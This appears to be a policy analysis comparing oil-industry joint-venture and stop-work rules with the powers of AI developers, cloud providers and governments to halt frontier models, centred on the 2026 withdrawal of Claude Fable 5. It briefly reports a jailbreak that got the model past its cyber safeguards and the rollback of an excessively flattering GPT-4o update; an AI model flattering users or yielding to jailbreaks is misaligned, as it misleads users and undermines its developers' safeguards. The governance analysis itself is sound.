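The single Class F share held by Anthropic's founders outvotes all the Class A shares together. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their joint company for 90 days.

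The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote that the founders control. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they choose new trustees themselves. This arrangement is meant to help Anthropic balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The trustees could choose directors who take safety seriously and remove those who ignore it.

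The trustees can't order a halt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the existing directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to instruct management. That might change the company's course over several months, but it would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

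Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they leave for a competitor, which keeps its votes away from rivals' staff.

Outside investors once had slightly more influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement shortly before the share offering, when holders of voting preferred shares elected one director. Earlier versions of the charter required either that director or 61 percent of the board to approve certain decisions. A confidential agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned safety.

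Amazon and Google can still influence Anthropic as suppliers and sales channels. Zinner adds that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### When a safety veto looks like control

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It used its legal power to demand information from all five companies. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud providers had, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted on their partners' decisions, some rights of control and some exclusivity. The providers could also see sensitive technical and business information that other companies might not be able to get.

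The FTC staff, who were studying competition, worried that such rights might lock developers in to one cloud or give a large rival an unfair view of their plans. The same rights could be useful for safety, because a cloud provider that sees a developer's test results may notice a danger that the developer has missed or played down.

By then Microsoft had given up one such right, its non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board. It had taken the seat after the directors dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023. An observer can't block anything but hears what the directors hear, though McCauley's experience suggests that even directors may not be told enough. Microsoft left the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership. It said the reason was the new board's good progress.

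Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same partnerships under merger law, which covers more than full takeovers. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over a company's commercial policy. Above it are de facto control, where one company in practice decides the other's policy, and a controlling interest. The CMA considers shareholdings, board seats and other ties such as supply contracts. It may examine a stake of 15 percent or more, and occasionally a smaller one. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are both just below 15 percent, though this may be a coincidence.

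The three cases ended without a full investigation, for different reasons.

- In September 2024 the CMA closed the Amazon case because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small for a review. It therefore didn't have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI back in 2019, and by then had a high level of it. But Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control, so there was no new change of control to review.

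A company that wants a safety veto today can take only limited comfort from these outcomes. Anthropic is now far too large to rely on the reason that ended the Amazon case. Britain's turnover threshold is now £100 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's worldwide revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and it would exceed the threshold if just 1 percent of that came from Britain.

A right to block releases is also a more obvious form of influence than a non-voting share. A developer earns its money from models, so a partner that can block their release has a say in what it sells and when. Oil companies accept vetoes from rivals more easily because a veto over one field leaves them free to drill elsewhere, whereas a veto over a developer's next frontier model could hold back most of its business.

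This puts safety and competition policy in tension. A catastrophe is easier to prevent if someone outside the developer can see the evidence and refuse to go ahead. The cloud providers have the money, machines and expertise to do this, but they are the companies whose influence competition authorities most want to limit, so their lawyers will probably prefer non-voting shares and no safety role.

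### Could a narrow veto avoid the problem?

European Union merger rules suggest how to draft a safety veto. A minority investor can acquire joint control through vetoes over a company's budget, business plan, major investments or senior appointments, but not through vetoes that merely protect its money, such as one over winding up the company. A safety veto falls between these two kinds. A general right to refuse any release that the partner considers unsafe would look much like a veto over the business plan.

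A narrower version might let a cloud provider delay a release for 30 days if the model crossed a danger threshold that the developer had already published in its safety framework. The provider's safety staff would see the relevant test results but could not pass them to colleagues who build or sell competing models. An independent panel would then decide whether the delay should continue. The provider would have no say over prices, features, customers or which cloud the developer uses.

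Such a clause would probably not amount to control under the European rules. The British test is less predictable because material influence is easier to establish than control and the CMA looks at the whole relationship. A 30-day veto might make little difference on its own but could matter more alongside a large stake, a supply contract and a major sales channel. In the United States, the duty to notify mergers in advance depends mainly on voting shares, so the clause might not trigger it. The clause could still weaken an investor's claim to be passive, and the authorities can challenge harmful deals that nobody had to notify.

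A partnership can also survive a merger review. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and the partnership continued. For a company that already has material influence, a narrow safety veto would matter under merger law mainly if it helped give the company de facto control. For Amazon or Google, such a veto might trigger a review that they have so far avoided, with months of delay and legal costs. They could ask an authority for guidance before signing, though informal advice wouldn't bind the authority.

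A developer would still suspect a rival's motives for even a short delay. Giving the veto to the independent panel would remove most of that suspicion and much of the competition problem. The cloud provider could still ask the panel to act and promise to stop serving the model if the panel told it to. The panel would need that promise because the India test showed that a company with a model on its own servers can go ahead without anyone's approval.

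## Stopping work in an emergency

An operating committee may take weeks to approve a well, but a crew losing control of one has only minutes to act. Oil companies' agreements therefore let the operator act first in an emergency and report to its partners afterwards. American offshore rules also give every worker the power to stop dangerous work. No AI partnership appears to have comparable rules. When Amazon's researchers found a way around an Anthropic model's safeguards in June 2026, the matter reached the White House within days, and the model went offline only after a government order.

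### How an offshore crew stops work

Under the AAPL form, an operator that faces an explosion, fire, flood or other sudden emergency may take whatever steps it thinks necessary to protect life and property. It can spend what it needs without asking its partners, but must tell them as soon as possible. The international form makes a similar exception to its budget rules. Partners can't delay the work to discuss the bill, but they may dispute it later.

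The power to stop work in an emergency belongs to the operator as a company, but the people who notice a danger first often work for someone else, such as a drilling contractor. American regulators deal with this through the safety programme that every offshore operator must have. BOEMRE, the regulator that made the programme compulsory in 2010, wrote that it meant to hold the operator accountable for the overall safety of the facility, including its contractors' safety policies. Federal regulations list 17 required parts of the programme. Two of them, stop-work authority (30 CFR 250.1930) and ultimate work authority (30 CFR 250.1931), cover stopping work and were added in 2013.

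Anyone on the facility can stop work that poses an imminent danger, without needing seniority, proof or a vote. CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* gives all personnel the responsibility and authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop such work or refuse to do it. An imminent danger is anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

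OSHAcademy's *Ultimate Work Authority Requirements* explains that ultimate work authority belongs to one named person, who makes the final decision to stop work or take other action. Everyone must always know who this person is, including when the role passes to someone else. FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for UWA?* states that in an emergency this person may take whatever action they judge most effective. If several rigs or platforms are working together, the operator must name one person with authority over the whole operation.

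A stop then goes through these steps:

1. A worker sees an imminent danger and tells the people doing the job to stop.
2. They must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job makes sure it stops in an orderly way, since abandoning a task halfway can be dangerous too.
3. The person with ultimate work authority decides whether the danger is real and, if so, when it has passed.
4. Work resumes only after that decision, which the operator must put in writing as soon as practicable.

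The rules let anyone stop a job, but only one person can restart it. When a worker stops a job unnecessarily, the partners usually lose some rig time. New workers learn the procedure in their induction, and crews review it at safety meetings.

Operators don't routinely publish their records of stops, so it is hard to establish how often workers use their power to stop work. A large offshore rig can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and a contractor's employee may doubt the promise of no reprisal if the contractor wants more work from the same operator. Company policy gave the crew of the Deepwater Horizon the right to stop work before the 2010 disaster, but nobody used it in time.

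AI developers don't appear to give their employees an equivalent right to stop work. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but a report doesn't stop a training run.

### What developers can stop, and what they have stopped

A developer has the clearest right to halt its own model. It can end a training run, refuse to release the result or shut down its service. It needs a cloud provider's help to stop copies that the provider runs, and it can't recall weights that it has published for anyone to download. OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution in July 2025, when it delayed the release of a downloadable model to run more safety tests.

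OpenAI has also withdrawn a model after release. In April 2025, it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. This was easy because OpenAI could restore the previous version and customers lost almost nothing.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more formal power to stop work. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI gave undertakings about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. The undertakings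 also provided that the committee's chair would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, and could attend the company's board meetings.

These promises give the committee more backing than the Deployment Safety Board appears to have had, because two public officials can object if OpenAI breaks them. The promises cover halting releases, but it is unclear whether the committee could also end a training run or stop employees from using an unreleased model. OpenAI has not announced that the committee has blocked any release.

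From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its protections fell behind their abilities. It removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer would achieve little if its competitors carried on. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the share-offering documents that Anthropic would not slow frontier model development on its own.

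A month later, Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest part of a training run. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, which is how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

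These measures cover training, public release and some internal use, so they go further than OpenAI's undertakings. But Anthropic adopted them voluntarily and can end them at any time. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The announcement is evidence that a developer can pause without its partners' consent, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long and expensive pause.

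### Cloud providers and investors

Cloud providers reserve broad rights to suspend their customers. AWS's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use endangers the service or other people, or could make AWS liable. Google Cloud's standard terms let Google suspend a customer immediately to protect its systems or other customers, and require it to lift the suspension once the problem is resolved. A catastrophe involving a model on their servers could plausibly meet either test.

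However, cloud providers wrote these standard terms for ordinary customers and for problems such as an account sending out malicious software. A developer that spends billions on computing negotiates its own contract, parts of which are secret. The standard terms also allow a provider to suspend service but don't require it to. No cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer for safety reasons.

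The technical ability to halt a model is much less doubtful. AWS could presumably take Claude off Bedrock within minutes, but an attacker could open an account on another service that offers the model.

Elon Musk has claimed a wider power for SpaceX. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Musk had called Anthropic evil three months earlier, but after the announcement he wrote on X that he had met its senior staff and been impressed. He also wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduces the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm.

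The official announcement did not mention this right, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract does. SpaceX may not need it, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to SpaceX share-offering documents described in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. A halt for harming humanity would presumably be faster. But unlike the offshore rules, Musk's statement does not define the danger or say how work could restart. It also leaves the decision to a competitor. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the wording of such a provision mattered less than who controlled it, since Musk "can change his mind".

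Investing in an AI company does not appear to give any investor the right to stop a model. An investor can sell its shares, complain to management or refuse to put in more money. It can also call the government, as Amazon reportedly did in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, which helps them find and fix software weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the American and British governments and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

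Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, as Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Only anonymous sources have described what Amazon did next, and their accounts differ. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and added that other developers' models worried him too. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government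 had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) mentions calls from at least five other companies. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

The government contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as writing publicly that officials had asked the company to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model" and that Amodei had refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. The two sides disagree about how much warning and explanation Anthropic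 received, but neither claims that the company agreed to withdraw the models voluntarily.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available. The licence requirement was to last until further notice, and Lutnick explained how to apply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

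Anthropic obeyed but objected the same evening. It had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Sacks replied that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

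Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number later passed 100. The signatories argued that the jailbreak allowed only a security review of code, which defenders need, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security bug, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

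The signatories had an interest in keeping a useful tool, but Anthropic's later tests supported their position. Every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

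Press reports suggest that Amazon's warning may have triggered the order without being its main cause. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group with links to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not say what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. *The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

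Amazon's motives are no clearer, since it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. One industry analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy", and another thought Amazon would not suffer much if the leading developer had a setback.

### How service resumed

Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. Sources told Bloomberg that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, then met Lutnick, and that officials said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their concerns (Bloomberg, carried by Fortune, 2026).

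Mythos came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users individually. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply the model to a list of organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to the letter reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

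The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, almost three weeks after its withdrawal, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the three large cloud platforms as quickly as possible. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

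Anthropic also accepted conditions, agreeing to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not meet these conditions or if circumstances changed, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to its most capable models.

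Amazon acted somewhat like an offshore worker who reports a danger. On a platform, the crew would have had to stop while the person with ultimate work authority investigated. If that person had found no real danger, work might have resumed within hours. Amazon had no right to force a pause, so Anthropic judged the evidence itself and kept the model running. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused the model or moved to fix the problem. Anthropic would answer that it had checked and found no reason to pause.

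Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a halt. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. The scale could serve the same purpose for AI as the definition of imminent danger does for offshore oil and gas. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against a power grid, Anthropic proposes to start introducing protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

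### Many stop powers or few

The case for letting several companies stop a model is that one company may miss a danger or have reasons to ignore it. Suppose each of three companies has a 60 percent chance of noticing a real danger and acting on it. If only one can stop the model, the chance that nobody does is 40 percent. If all three can and they decide independently, the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent.

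Letting more companies stop the model also makes false alarms more likely. If each company has a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping the model in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one wrongful stop rises from 5 percent with one company to about 14 percent with three. In practice, their decisions would not be fully independent. AWS and Anthropic see different customers' traffic, which makes their decisions more independent, but both earn money from Claude and might hesitate over the same evidence.

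Wrongly stopping a widely used model matters more than wrongly stopping most offshore jobs. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it became unavailable. It had been out for only a few days, and customers could still use older Claude models. Losing a model they had relied on for a year would be much worse. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that an erratic American approach could also leave allies less able to protect their power, water and communications from attack.

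Giving others the power to stop a model can also make companies more secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order might discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. The same could happen between partners. A developer that expected a rival to use its test results as grounds for a halt might share less, leaving its partners without the information they need to decide when to stop a model.

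The offshore rules suggest a way to let many companies stop work without giving any of them a lasting veto. An AI version might let any partner that runs a model suspend it on its own servers for, say, 72 hours. The partner would have to send its evidence to the developer and the other cloud providers immediately. The independent panel that ruled on delayed releases could then decide, at any hour, whether the others must stop too and when service could resume. A partner that repeatedly stopped a model without good grounds could lose the right to do so. A partial stop would often be enough, since a filter can block one kind of request while the model continues to handle others, much as a crew can stop one lift without shutting down the platform.

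The case for letting many parties stop work is stronger before release, because no customer yet depends on the model. A mistaken halt to training wastes time and money, but it doesn't interrupt a hospital's work. Once the model is in public use, many parties could still hold the power to suspend it, but any suspension should be short. In June the government's power had no fixed limit, and the official who imposed the stop also decided when it would end.

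It is also doubtful whether that power would survive a court challenge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the export rules for AI systems that people use over the internet. Even so, Anthropic complied within hours, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request.

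| Party | Legal right to stop | Technical ability | Speed | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore worker | Any work that poses an imminent danger | Tells the crew, who must comply | Immediate | The person with ultimate work authority decides, and the operator records it |
| Oil operator | May act in an emergency without a vote | Controls the site | Immediate | Same as above |
| OpenAI | Its own models; its safety committee can halt releases | Controls its own service, but Microsoft runs the copies on Foundry | Days for the 2025 GPT-4o update | None published |
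| Anthropic | Its own models | Controls its own service, but AWS and Google run some copies | Under five hours in June 2026 | Its own decision, unless the government has intervened |
| AWS, Google and Microsoft | Suspension under standard terms; some contracts with developers are secret | Only their own servers | Probably minutes | Varies; Google must lift a suspension once the problem is resolved |
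| SpaceX | Musk claims one, but the contract is unconfirmed | Only its own data centres | Probably minutes | None published |
| Investors | None found | None as investors | Depends on whom they persuade | None |
| US government | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Orders the developer to act | About nine hours from the reported first deadline call to withdrawal | The commerce secretary decides |

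## Contracts that make stopping expensive

A company may have the right to stop a model but hesitate because it would still have to pay its bills. Oil partners face the same problem, since a licence can oblige them to drill by a fixed date and an idle rig still costs money. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, and must pay at least $276 billion of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic still delayed a training run in November 2026, but these commitments would make a long shutdown of its service much harder to survive.

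### What a delay costs oil companies

A petroleum licence usually comes with a minimum work obligation. The partners might promise the government a seismic survey and two exploration wells within three years, often backed by a guarantee from a bank or parent company. If they don't drill in time, they may have to pay for the missing wells and give up the area. An American onshore lease normally expires after a few years unless a well is producing. Partners who stop for safety shortly before a deadline could therefore lose the whole field.

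Operators usually hire rigs by the day and keep paying while a rig waits. In *Seadrill Ghana v Tullow Ghana* (2018), the operator, Tullow, had hired a rig for about $600,000 a day. An international tribunal then barred new wells in one of Tullow's fields during a border dispute between Ghana and Ivory Coast. Tullow ended the contract under its force majeure clause, which excuses a party when certain events outside its control prevent it from performing. The English High Court accepted that the ban was such an event but found that the rig also had no work because Tullow lacked government approval for drilling in another field, which the contract did not excuse. Tullow faced a bill of about $254 million. Its partner Kosmos argued that the operating committee had never approved the rig contract, and won a separate arbitration over whether it had to share the cost.

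A partner can't stop the work by refusing to pay, either. Suppose company C, with its 20 percent, withholds its $20 million share of a $100 million well. Under the international model form, A and B must cover the gap in proportion to their own interests, so A pays an extra $12.5 million and B an extra $7.5 million. While C is in default, it loses its vote, access to data and share of the oil. If it still doesn't pay, the others may be able to take over its interest. Some agreements force a sale at a discount instead, because a court might treat outright forfeiture as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

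Force majeure clauses relieve only some of this pressure. Under both the AAPL and the international forms, they excuse a party from doing the work but not from paying what it owes. A suspension by the regulator can help more. Under American federal offshore rules, the regulator can suspend work that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm. The company normally gets the lost time added to its lease, but not if its gross negligence or wilful violation led to the suspension.

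### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts with its three main cloud providers contain take-or-pay commitments, which are also common in gas sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end a contract early only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

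These terms oblige Anthropic to pay, but apparently not to train or release anything, which makes them milder than an oil licence that requires the holder to drill a well. They may also allow a short pause. If a contract measures spending over its whole term, Anthropic can use less capacity for six weeks and more later, but if it measures spending every year, a pause near the end of the year could be costly.

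Other commitments are less firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as obtaining finance, premises or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion should fall due before October 2027.

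Press totals for Anthropic's commitments differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) are both based on the first version of the filing, dated 26 October. Anthropic published fuller figures on 2 November and raised the total again on 10 November, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

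| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | An earlier, slightly lower figure for those minimums, plus up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Kahn | The $389.9 billion plus other cloud deals, including Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips from 2028 |
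| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion plus chip deals |
| $895.4 billion | Sean and Cape Fear Advisors | All commitments in the 2 November filing |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations in the 10 November filing |

Kahn's $750 billion matches the sum of the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of rent for chips in Anthropic's own dedicated data centres, and the upper estimate of $150 billion for the Google-designed chips. The $389.9 billion includes the full SpaceX amount, although either side can end those contracts long before Anthropic has spent that much. Only the $276.2 billion fairly measures what Anthropic owes the three clouds whether or not it uses the capacity, and even that amount depends on the clouds delivering the capacity.

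OpenAI's commitments are harder to break down. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, and the next month it announced a seven-year, $38 billion deal with AWS. The announcements did not specify what OpenAI would owe if it used less. It has since changed its arrangements with Microsoft and made a new deal with Amazon, so the current sums may differ. OpenAI has also depended heavily on one supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft.

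### Money that depends on growth

Some suppliers have also promised Anthropic money on conditions that halting a model could affect. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a commitment of up to $20 billion from Google, available until December 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if that revenue falls short. Google bought shares in November, which may have reduced the remaining amount by up to $10 billion.

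Anthropic says it has usually exceeded the revenue targets. A pause in training would not immediately reduce revenue, but stopping all sales for six weeks would remove about 12 percent of a year's revenue if sales were steady. Since the targets are secret, outsiders can't tell whether that loss would make Anthropic miss one.

Amazon's promise of up to $15 billion depends on computing capacity instead. Anthropic can draw $5 billion each time it reaches a capacity milestone, so withdrawing a model might not delay the money, but adding capacity more slowly could. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Oil operators have a similar protection, a lien on a non-paying partner's share of the oil.

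Broadcom's notes, which can cover up to $42 billion of chip rent, would cost Anthropic more if it got into difficulty. Rijo reports that a note normally carries 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Unpaid interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow by about $93 million in a year at the lower rate and $136 million at the higher one. Anthropic could pause training without breaching a contract, but a shutdown that left it unable to meet its obligations might trigger the higher rate. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had warned investors of potential conflicts of interest in the loan.

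Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone have committed money to a $63 billion scheme to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). These outside lenders have a strong interest in Anthropic paying its rent on time, but no known role in deciding whether its models are safe.

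### SpaceX's notice terms and the price of six weeks

The SpaceX contracts are the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but their terms have changed. In late May 2026 Musk called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce.

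SpaceX's June share prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that either company could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. Three months plus 90 days is roughly 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the same terms. The Next Web understood him to mean that the notice period came after the 180 days.

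By October the two companies had amended the deal. Anthropic told investors that it would pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December. Under one of the two current agreements, neither side can give notice before January 2027 or leave before early April. Under the other, those dates are March and the end of May.

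The capacity costs $3.1 billion a month, which is $37.2 billion a year, or about $715 million a week. Six weeks of capacity, the minimum length of Anthropic's training delay, would cost about $4.3 billion.

A pause in pretraining would waste much less than that if Anthropic used the machines for other work, such as serving customers, testing existing models for dangerous abilities or running smaller experiments. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used its first SpaceX capacity to raise customers' usage limits. If Anthropic kept three-quarters of the machines busy during the pause, about $1.1 billion of capacity would go to waste. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily lease the capacity to others if the contracts ended, because frontier computing was in short supply.

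A six-week pause could therefore waste at most $4.3 billion of SpaceX capacity. The total cost could be higher, because Anthropic might also leave other suppliers' machines idle and the delayed model would start earning money later.

### Do the commitments weaken the power to stop?

In principle, a bill that Anthropic must pay whether or not it stops shouldn't affect its decision. By stopping, it loses only what the machines would have earned or discovered. But it still needs cash to pay the bill, and most of its revenue comes from business customers who pay by use. Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic can't leave its main cloud providers so easily.

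That makes halting the service far more expensive than halting training. If Anthropic stopped selling all its models for six weeks, it would lose about $7.8 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while about $8.2 billion of commitments would fall due. Halting one model would cost less if customers switched to another of its models.

The pressure will probably grow. According to figures in EconoTimes, Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion, annualized. Some of the commitments are conditional and may lapse, but Anthropic told investors that it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet them. It would find it hard to stop developing better models for a year while its rivals carried on.

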